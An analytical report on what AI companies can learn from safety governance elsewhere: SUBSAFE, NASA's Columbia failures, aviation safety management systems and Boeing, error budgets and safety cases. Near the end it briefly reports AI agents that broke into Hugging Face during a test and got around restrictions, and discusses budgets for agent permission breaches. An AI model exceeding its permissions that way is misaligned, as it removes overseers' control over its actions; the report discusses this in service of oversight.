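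In the release example, the owner would have to report the 30% estimate to the chief executive and the board, if the company required urgent reports between its regular ones. Management would still decide, and only the board could overrule it, because British regulators approve people, not products. The owner could refuse to sign a required statement, which might delay the launch, but the chief executive could look for someone else to sign. The owner would answer personally afterwards, but the penalty might be too small to change the decision. If the owner holds 0.1% of the company, they bear $200,000 of the $200 million cost of waiting. If they also earn $3 million a year and, like Staley, face two penalties of 10% of income, the fines total $600,000 before any discount. In the earlier case, where a 1% chance of disaster made waiting worthwhile for society, the expected fine is 0.3 × 0.01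 × $600,000, or $1,800, if regulators act only after a disaster. For the expected fine to outweigh the owner's $200,000, regulators would have to penalise more than a third of careless releases, including many that turn out to do no harm.

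## A technical authority that the project cannot overrule

A technical authority is an engineering body outside a project's chain of command whose approval the project needs. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one. Before a submarine goes to sea, the technical authority and two other separate offices must all agree that it is safe from flooding, and any of the three can halt the process. This makes a refusal much harder to get around than at a bank, which can replace an executive who refuses to sign off a launch with one who will. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. NASA, which let its Space Shuttle managers control much more of their own safety work, lost two shuttles and their crews.

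### The loss of the Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a committee of Congress, describes the likely sequence. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably formed in the air pipes and blocked them.

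The shipyard had some warning of this. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. They found that 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, but it still sailed. An AI company would do much the same if it tested a model only until the launch date, found something worrying and launched it anyway.

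Investigators never established the exact cause, but they found faults in the specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. Records of some work were incomplete or missing. The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking and issued its requirements that December.

### Three offices that have to agree

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes the programme in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The programme divides responsibility among three offices, an arrangement the Navy calls the separation of powers. Programme managers are responsible for the cost, schedule and quality of the submarines. They make many of the decisions but can choose only among design options that the technical authority has accepted. For example, a manager who is short of money can pick the cheapest acceptable valve but not one that falls below the standard.

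The technical authority sets those standards and decides when to waive them. Its engineers hold formal warrants for particular subjects and answer personally for their decisions. If a part does not meet the standard, the engineer with the warrant assesses the risk, discusses it with the other two offices, and approves or refuses a waiver. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy treats such waivers as exceptions.

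The third office, for safety and quality assurance, runs the programme and checks that everyone, including the technical authority, complies. Second-line staff in a company often both write the rules and monitor compliance. SUBSAFE gives these jobs to different people, so the engineers who set a standard don't also judge how well the programme enforces it.

When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior officer, with representatives of the other two offices present. The officer checks whether everyone agrees and deals with any dissent. Each office can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem it has raised. A second review takes place after the trials, before the Navy allows unrestricted operations.

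All three offices belong to the same command, and the safety office is in the directorate whose head certifies submarines after major overhauls. The offices are independent of the project's budget and schedule, but not of the Navy. Leveson writes that the structure works only because top management supports it. Programme managers must meet the requirements even when they complain that doing so will stop them delivering a submarine.

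### Certification and audits

SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and easier to accept.

Within that scope, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and tests. It relies on "objective quality evidence", which means facts from observation, measurement or testing that somebody else can verify. One example is a signed record of a weld, without which the Navy will not certify the weld, however well it was done. The Navy does not use probabilistic risk estimates for certification, because they are usually impossible to verify. The records stay on file for the life of the submarine, and anyone who later repairs a certified system must document the work and sign for it.

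Auditors check a sample of each submarine's records and equipment before sea trials. They also visit the shipyards, contractors and offices that do the work. A typical team has 20 to 30 people. About four-fifths of them come from other SUBSAFE facilities and can bring what they learn back to their own workplaces.

The Navy added these visits after discovering in the mid-1980s that the programme was deteriorating. According to Sullivan, reviews found that past success had made people complacent and they had begun to treat the standards as goals. The decline had gone unnoticed because the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in more than twenty years. Until then, auditors had examined individual submarines but not the organisations responsible for them. Since 1986 they have audited every level, including headquarters, every two years.

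### What the loss record can prove

Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and Leveson counts 15, or about one every three years either way. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

The Navy leaves the loss of Scorpion out of SUBSAFE's record because the submarine was not certified. The most likely cause, an explosion of one of her own torpedoes, was also outside the programme's scope. Both are good reasons to exclude her when measuring how well certification prevents flooding. But she was uncertified because the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, had allowed a shortened overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections while the Navy was under Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea. A company that copies SUBSAFE should still take Scorpion into account, because the head of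 the service could exempt a submarine from the programme even though project managers could not overrule the technical authority.

The usual comparison also makes SUBSAFE look slightly better than it should. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list came in the 18 years before the programme began, or one every six years, so the rate had already halved. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have expected six or seven losses in the 40 years to 2003. If the chance of a loss was one in six each year, the probability of none at all was

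(5/6)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.07%.

The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck. It is much harder to say how much of it came from the separation of powers, because the Navy also changed the pipes, the valves and the emergency system for surfacing. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on. One sailor died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine returned to port under its own power. This is good evidence that the certified equipment works. An organisation with a different structure might have built equally good equipment, although it would have found it easier to cut corners.

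### Safety staff who depended on the Shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

The Shuttle programme controlled its own costs, schedule, technical requirements and waivers to those requirements. It also decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's field centres, so the safety staff relied on funding from the programme they were checking. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at different points in the safety process. He ran a pre-launch review in which he was supposed to assess his own work independently.

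NASA had heard this criticism before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but, as Congress's auditors pointed out in 1990, left safety staff elsewhere dependent on other programmes and centres for money. In 2002 a task force proposed that every launch should need three "keys", one held by an independent safety body. The Columbia investigators thought the idea imperfect but agreed that such a body should be able to stop a launch.

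NASA officials told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the safety staff said very little in the meetings about the foam. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. The investigators thought that managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

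Waivers had also become so routine that the approval process meant little. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of schedule and cost pressure. The launches it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks may account for only part of this gap, because commercial operators may have flown different rockets and taken more risks.

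### The authority NASA created

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the Shuttle. It would set the standards, be the only body able to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

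Their chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, made a similar point to Congress that October, after a dispute over whether to send a new crew to the International Space Station. According to SpaceNews, he said the system itself had not dealt with the problem. He did not want NASA to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment once cost and schedule pressures returned.

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer in 2005 and soon reorganised it. It now has separate branches for engineering, safety and health, which NASA funds outside programme budgets. Programme managers can appeal against the branches' decisions, ultimately to the head of NASA. A task group monitoring the Shuttle's return to flight accepted NASA's plan for the authority in 2005, but seven of its members complained that managers had still not absorbed some of the lessons of the accident.

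The Shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing a crew. That says very little about the new authority. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already

(111/113)²² ≈ 68%.

### Withholding permission

When a technical authority withholds permission, the project has to wait, whereas management can hear the objections of a second line, such as a risk department, and go ahead anyway. This difference matters most when evidence is missing. A second line can argue for delay because a test is unfinished, but executives can reject that argument. If a technical authority requires the test, the project cannot proceed without a result.

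Giving the chief risk officer a veto, as the Three Lines model permits, provides part of this authority. The officer would also need control over the technical standard. Otherwise the product team could decide which tests were necessary, pass them all and leave the officer with no grounds for a veto.

In the release example, the technical authority would learn of the 30% estimate because it would have specified the tests and would receive the results. Management would still decide when and how to launch, but only among acceptable options. It could wait for the decisive test, or release on time with the stronger safeguards that the policy requires above the threshold, if they were ready. It could not release in 14 days with ordinary safeguards, because the authority could prevent that by not signing. The chief executive might then try to exempt the model, as the Chief of Naval Operations did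 with Scorpion, so the rules should allow only the board to grant an exemption, in writing. Afterwards, the records would show who had approved what. The authority would sometimes be too cautious. If it ignored costs, it would insist on the delay even for a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which does not justify the cost of the delay.

### An independent agency inside an AI lab

Nobody has yet proposed copying SUBSAFE exactly, but there is a related proposal. In the Lawfare article *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) suggests rebuilding a lab's safety team on the model of agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Presidents cannot easily control the Federal Reserve because its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and it funds itself with interest on the securities it holds.

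Members of Caputo's safety team would have similar protection against dismissal. The board would have to ratify their appointments, and a separate fund would pay them even if the company stopped growing. His main example is OpenAI, where the chief executive appointed the internal Safety Advisory Group, so the board relied on information from people chosen by the executive it was supposed to oversee.

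Funding should be easy, since a team of 50 people costing $1 million each would cost no more in a year than one week's delay in the release example. Tenure is harder to set, because a 14-year term would be longer than OpenAI has existed and knowledge of how to test AI models goes out of date quickly. Terms of perhaps five years would be more practical. The director of the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, another example the Columbia investigators drew on, serves at least eight years.

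Caputo accepts that such a team would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products, and he notes that American courts have become less friendly to independent agencies. He also thinks government regulation would still be necessary. A more immediate difficulty is that the team would rely on the board for protection, and it can hardly be more secure than the directors themselves. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days and the board that had dismissed him was replaced.

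More importantly, Caputo's proposal would protect the team's independence without giving it the power to withhold approval. The team's members could give the board unwelcome news without fearing for their jobs, but executives would still decide on a release unless the board stopped them. This would make the second line much stronger. To make the team a technical authority, the company would also have to require its approval for every model release.

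*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a US government project, rather than a company, building AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

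Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have the advantage of acting earlier than a body that approves only releases, because somebody could steal a dangerous model or misuse it inside the organisation before its release. SUBSAFE likewise starts with a submarine's design. But a government racing a foreign rival would face the kind of pressure that led the Navy to defer Scorpion's inspections. She recognises this danger and wants leaders to be free to abandon the race if they cannot win it safely.

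### Whether it would work for AI

Leveson believes that most of what made SUBSAFE successful could work in private industry, and notes that private contractors already do much of the work on submarines. But those contractors have a single customer that insists on the rules. The Navy writes the requirements and pays for delays, and its own sailors drown if a submarine floods. Many designers and senior managers also go along on the sea trials. An AI company would bear only part of the harm from a bad release, so its technical authority would need a regulator, or a board willing to lose money, to insist that the rules be followed.

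Competition makes this harder. If one company holds back a model for four weeks, its customers may switch to a rival whose model is just as dangerous. The company then loses revenue and the public is no safer. A technical authority in every leading company would solve this problem, but only if the authorities all applied similar standards.

They would have trouble agreeing on them. A weld either meets its specification or doesn't, but AI evaluators disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous ability, and a model that fails a test may pass it when prompted better. Evaluators can produce objective quality evidence that they ran a particular test on a particular version of a model and got a particular score, but not that the model lacks the ability. The 30% estimate in the release example would not count as evidence under the Navy's rules.

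Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations researchers admire for their reliability, such as air traffic control, mostly run systems that their staff understand almost completely. Shuttle engineers, by contrast, had known about the foam for two decades and still did not fully understand it, and NASA could not wait for complete knowledge before every flight. AI companies are closer to NASA's position than to the Navy's. A technical authority would never approve a model if it demanded proof of safety, but if it accepted every reasonable explanation, it would soon accumulate waivers as NASA did. Directors could watch for this build-up by asking how many waivers were in force and how old they were.

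An AI company could set up a technical authority before its standards are settled. The Navy changed its submarine safety criteria 37 times in the first 11 years before turning them into a manual in 1974. A company could start with a narrow area, such as protecting model weights from theft, where security engineers already have clear pass-or-fail tests. It could extend the authority's scope to dangerous model abilities as the tests for them improved. While the scope is narrow, though, executives may cite the authority's approval as if it covered everything.

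Finding enough experts may be the biggest obstacle. Even the Navy has struggled, though it can recruit from a long-established profession. Its engineering command hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998 onwards to deal with cuts and an ageing workforce, but the net gain was only 300, and Sullivan was still worried about a shortage in 2003. Experts on frontier models are scarcer, and an authority without them would have to either block everything or approve projects based on whatever the researchers told it.

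Companies might do better to share their experts. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff when the Columbia investigators examined it, and they checked the work of the Air Force's contractors without working for any of them. A similar body for AI could serve several developers and offer specialists a career that did not depend on one company's success. But each developer would have to show its unreleased models to people who were also examining its rivals' models.

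## Safety management systems and learning from small failures

NASA had years of warning about foam coming off the Shuttle before it lost Columbia. Airlines deal with repeated, survivable warnings like these through a safety management system, an organisation-wide routine for finding hazards, controlling them and learning from incidents. One executive is accountable for the system. The managers who run the flights also look for what could go wrong and keep checking whether their precautions work. Boeing is a good test of the approach because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already accepted its safety management system when a panel blew out of one of its new aircraft in January 2024.

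### Four components and one executive

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the global standard for safety management systems in Annex 19 to the convention on civil aviation. The American version is Part 5 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it for airlines in 2015 and extended it to charter operators and aircraft manufacturers in 2024. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put a system in place.

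A safety management system has four components. The safety policy sets objectives and assigns accountability. Risk management involves identifying hazards, estimating the severity and likelihood of their effects, and adding controls. Assurance involves monitoring, auditing and investigating to check whether the controls work. Promotion covers training and communication.

The accountable executive signs the policy and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. Under the American rule, this person must have final authority over the operations and control the money and staff those operations need. An AI company could not satisfy this rule by naming a head of safety who has to ask someone else for engineers. The rule also requires the company to specify which levels of management may accept a risk, so that a supervisor cannot quietly accept one that more senior managers should decide on.

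Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards and incidents without fear of reprisal. The policy must also define unacceptable behaviour and when it leads to discipline, so this protection has limits. Manufacturers that both design and build an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months.

### One hazard, from report to new procedure

An invented case shows how the parts work together. Just before a departure, an airline mechanic finds fabric covers still on the tubes that measure the aircraft's airspeed. With the covers on, the pilots would have taken off without reliable speed readings. She removes them, and the flight leaves on time. She then files a confidential report admitting that she had already ticked the box for removing the covers.

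The airline's safety staff find three similar reports from the past year. Each time, a contractor washing the aircraft after the mechanic's check had put the covers back on to protect the tubes. The hazard came from the order in which the two firms did their jobs, though nobody had broken a rule. The American rule requires airlines to consider such interfaces when they look for hazards.

Next, the airline estimates the risk. A flight without speed readings could crash, so the airline's criteria rule out even a small likelihood. The maintenance manager proposes moving the check to the end of the list. The airline has to evaluate a control before introducing it, and when it does, it finds that the washing crew sometimes finish after the last check. So it also has the mechanic bring the covers to the cockpit, where the captain counts them.

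The airline must tell the contractor about the hazard and explain to its own staff why the procedure has changed. Otherwise they may treat the count as pointless and stop doing it. Supervisors then monitor the new step. If covers turn up on another aircraft, the control has failed and the airline has to repeat the risk assessment.

All of this depends on the mechanic's admission. If she had expected punishment, she could have taken the covers off and kept quiet.

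### The same people run operations and check them

At a company that relied on the Three Lines model, internal auditors might have found the problem with the covers in a yearly review, if they had chosen to look at aircraft washing. In a safety management system, the people doing the work report the problem, and their own managers change the procedure. Safety staff help with the analysis, but the managers are responsible for the hazard. Audits still provide information, as do incident investigations and routine operating data.

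The main drawback of a safety management system is its lack of independence. Part 5 does not require an auditor who reports to the board, and the executive who decides how much to spend on safety also benefits from flying more. Aviation partly makes up for this with a regulator that can demand evidence about the system. An AI company without such a regulator could combine the system with the Three Lines of Defense by having its managers run it and its internal auditors check it.

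### The two 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAXs. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor in each case triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

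The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. Better reporting could have helped the next crew and might have saved flight 610, though it would not have corrected the design. Even after flight 610 crashed, the MAX kept carrying passengers with the design uncorrected, and the second aircraft crashed 132 days later.

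Investigators also criticised how the FAA certified the MAX. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who must act independently of the company when they do it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors, which include production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", meaning that people who were supposed to represent the FAA worked for Boeing. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that engineers at other manufacturers faced undue pressure too.

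*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, describes how business pressure affected the safety evidence for Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful use in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe, although the MAX version differed in important ways. An AI company would make the same mistake if it relied on an earlier model's test results to justify releasing a new one.

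Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, took this as evidence that the rules were flawed.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

Congress responded to the crashes by ordering an expert review, which the FAA published in February 2024 as *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.

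In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal safety management system. It expanded its system across the company after the crashes, and in 2020 the FAA accepted the system covering commercial aircraft. The panel agreed that the procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks. But many employees did not know what the system was for or how it worked, and Boeing measured its safety training by completion, without testing what employees had learned.

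The reporting system had the most serious weaknesses. In 2019 Boeing opened a confidential portal called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. Managers who decided employees' pay and promotion might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

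More than 1,000 Boeing employees did delegated work for the FAA. Boeing had reduced interference by moving the management of this work away from its design engineers and business units, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who goes on furlough. Some of these employees said their bosses had treated them differently, or their assignments had changed, after they raised concerns about interference.

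Product safety determined only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus in 2022. Boeing also had no detailed procedure for identifying business decisions that affected safety. An AI company could easily overlook the same gap, because moving a launch earlier looks like a commercial decision even when it cuts testing short.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand. Its findings are therefore better evidence of what employees feared than of how often managers retaliated. But fear alone damages a reporting system, because people who expect retaliation will not report problems.

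### Boeing since the panel's report

The panel that blew out in January 2024 was a door plug, which fills an unused exit. Four bolts that should have held it were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and limited 737 production to 38 a month until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026).

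The FAA also fined Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, the months around the accident. In one case, an employee pressed a delegated certifier to approve a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, after the certifier had found that it did not meet the standards. Boeing's reorganisation should have prevented this kind of interference. The fine was the legal maximum, but in the release example it would cover the cost of less than half a day's delay. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing paid the fine in January 2026 and that the payment became public only in September.

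There are signs of improvement. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the agency again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026).

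But old problems keep coming to light. In November the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Such orders may concern aircraft built before Boeing's reforms, so they are weak evidence about the company today. The US transport department's inspector general is examining how well the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

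### ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI companies, in December 2023. The standard requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. Its list of controls includes a way for staff to report concerns. A company can pay an accredited outside firm to check its compliance and issue a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

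A certificate shows that auditors found a working routine in the part of the company they examined, which the company chooses. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard puts no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A certified company could follow every step and still misjudge a risk and release a harmful model. The FAA's acceptance of Boeing's system in 2020 was a similar approval, and it did not show whether employees trusted the reporting portal. Customers can reasonably prefer a certified supplier to one with no system, but the certificate is not a safety test of the model.

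### Error budgets

Software companies have a simpler way of learning from small failures. Engineers who keep large online services running, a discipline called site reliability engineering, agree in advance how much failure is tolerable. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. In a 30-day month, that allows

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

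of downtime. Once the service has used up its budget, the team stops releasing new features.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) counts failed requests instead of minutes. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Changes cause about 70% of outages, according to the policy. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review, with at least one top-priority task to fix the cause.

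Under this rule, senior managers decide beforehand how much failure to accept and monitoring software counts it, so no separate risk department is needed to argue for caution. Developers have a reason to test properly because careless changes use up their own budget and lose them their next release. Google does have reliability engineers who can block releases in some circumstances, but they can point to a number that everyone has already accepted, whereas a chief risk officer in the Three Lines model has to win the argument each time.

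Stopping releases also carries risks. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing new features during a freeze, the changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of failures when releases resume. Executives can also overrule the policy. Kroll and colleagues reject the claim in Google's textbook that error budgets remove the politics from these negotiations. In their view, the politics happens earlier, when leaders commit to the policy, and later overrides are still possible but deliberately made difficult.

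An AI company could set a similar budget for its agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Suppose it tolerates one serious breach of permissions per million tasks. If its agents complete 20 million tasks in four weeks, the budget is 20 breaches, and the 21st stops new releases. Developers would have a reason to classify breaches as minor, so someone outside their team should decide which ones count. Under Google's policy, disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer, but at an AI company that person may be under as much pressure to release as the developers.

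The bigger difference is who bears the harm. A company loses its own customers when it has an outage, so its leaders have a commercial reason to respect the budget. Kroll and colleagues accept that where companies lack such a reason, regulators or other outsiders may have to apply the pressure.

### Failures that give no warning

Safety management systems and error budgets both learn from failures that are frequent and survivable. The worst AI risks may offer neither quality. If every release had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company could still make 20 releases without one with probability

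0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1% per release, the company would need about 300 releases without one, which would take around 90 years at one release every 110 days. That estimate also treats every model as equally dangerous, even though each new one can do things the last could not.

In the release example, the launch would count as a new system, so the company would have to assess the hazard first. The evaluators, or anyone else who knew of the 30% estimate, could report it. The accountable executive would then decide whether the risk was acceptable with ordinary safeguards, and nobody else in management could stop the release. An error budget would not stop it either, because an unreleased model has caused no failures and so has used none of its budget. Afterwards the executive would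 answer for the decision, with a written risk assessment on file.

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous accidents but did not act on them. The 737 MAX crashes and the foam strikes on the Space Shuttle support this. But investigators who already know the outcome can easily pick out the warnings that mattered and forget how many similar ones led to nothing. Kroll and colleagues also object to treating AI as so new that the lessons of other industries do not apply, but most of the accidents involved technology that had been in use for years.

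A stronger reply is that AI systems now produce near misses too. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face during a test without causing a catastrophe. Incidents like this show how agents get around restrictions and how long people take to notice. A company can investigate each one, as the airline did with the covers. These incidents reveal less about other dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, where the first success could be catastrophic. But a company can still count the attempts that got past one safeguard and failed at the next.

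Companies can also learn from imagined failures and from small ones they cause on purpose. Kroll and colleagues describe the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons, and chaos engineering, in which operators deliberately break parts of a live system to practise recovering. An AI company could switch off one of its monitors during a closed exercise and see whether anyone noticed.

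Companies would learn more from near misses if they shared them. In Washington state, Boeing, its machinists' union and the FAA have an agreement for confidential, non-punitive reporting, and the expert panel wanted it at every Boeing site. AI developers could have a similar arrangement with a regulator, but they would be reluctant to report embarrassing failures that harmed nobody, especially if their executives faced personal fines. The regulator could reduce this reluctance by promising not to penalise failures that a company reports promptly, while keeping the power to punish a manager who receives a report and fails to act on it.

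## Permission to proceed only on a written safety case

A new AI model has no record of failures in use, so its developer needs some other reason to believe that releasing it is safe. A safety case sets out that reason in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The company must make the argument before starting the activity, and someone else can reject it.

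This reverses the burden of proof, as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do. The reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the product team has to persuade them otherwise.

A safety case also lets the operator decide how to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas the US Navy's technical authority tells a shipyard what a sound weld is. Buhl and colleagues like this flexibility because AI changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. But the operator must argue about the outcome, and listing the good practices it followed is not enough.

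### Piper Alpha and the 1992 regulations

The best-known safety case regime was created after a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump. Nobody had told them that the day shift had removed a safety valve from it and covered the opening with a metal plate. Gas leaked out and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire, and then the gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Many of the others died in the accommodation block, waiting for helicopters that could not land.

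Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He criticised the operator, Occidental, for a superficial attitude to major hazards. Its managers had assumed that the work permit system was functioning because nobody reported problems with it. He also criticised the regulator, whose inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster without discovering how badly the permit system worked. The inspector's department was responsible for both safety and promoting oil production.

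Cullen concluded that checking platforms against detailed rules had not made operators think about how a platform might be destroyed. He made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no stake in production, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Each operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that its management system could control them. A new platform's operator had to submit its safety case at least six months before starting up. Existing platforms had until November 1995 to obtain acceptance, and running one without an accepted case became a crime.

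When HSE accepted a safety case, it meant that HSE was satisfied with the operator's approach, but HSE did not certify the platform as safe. The operator remained responsible. This division of responsibility suits a regulator that knows less than the company, but it also lets the regulator say after an accident that the safety argument was the company's.

In the 30 years after the regulations took effect, no fire or explosion on a British platform killed people on anything like the scale of Piper Alpha. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Britain had produced gas offshore for about 21 years before the disaster, so the earlier rate was roughly one such accident in 21 years. At that rate, the chance of 30 years without one was already

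(20/21)³⁰ ≈ 23%.

Operators also fitted emergency shut-off valves to pipelines in those years. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that companies had often let safety-critical equipment deteriorate, even though each installation needed an accepted safety case. Research on other industries is also inconclusive. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence and more would be hard to collect.

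### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

An RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe in a compartment beside the wing. The pipe and the refuelling equipment had been there for more than twenty years, and the aircraft had a safety case meant for identifying this sort of danger.

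Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in October 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. BAE rated a fuel leak in the compartment as improbable, despite the fleet's history of leaks. It left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work.

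Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved believed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documenting what they already knew. The ministry's project team gave the task to a fairly junior manager and did not supervise him closely. The team's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported BAE's work without having read BAE's reports. Budget cuts and reorganisation had distracted senior officers from airworthiness.

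The Nimrod safety case had an author, a reviewer and a customer who signed it, as it should have, but nobody involved expected to find a fault. An AI company could easily make the same mistake with the fifth or sixth model in a series, when the earlier models have caused no disaster and the safety team can copy most of the previous safety case.

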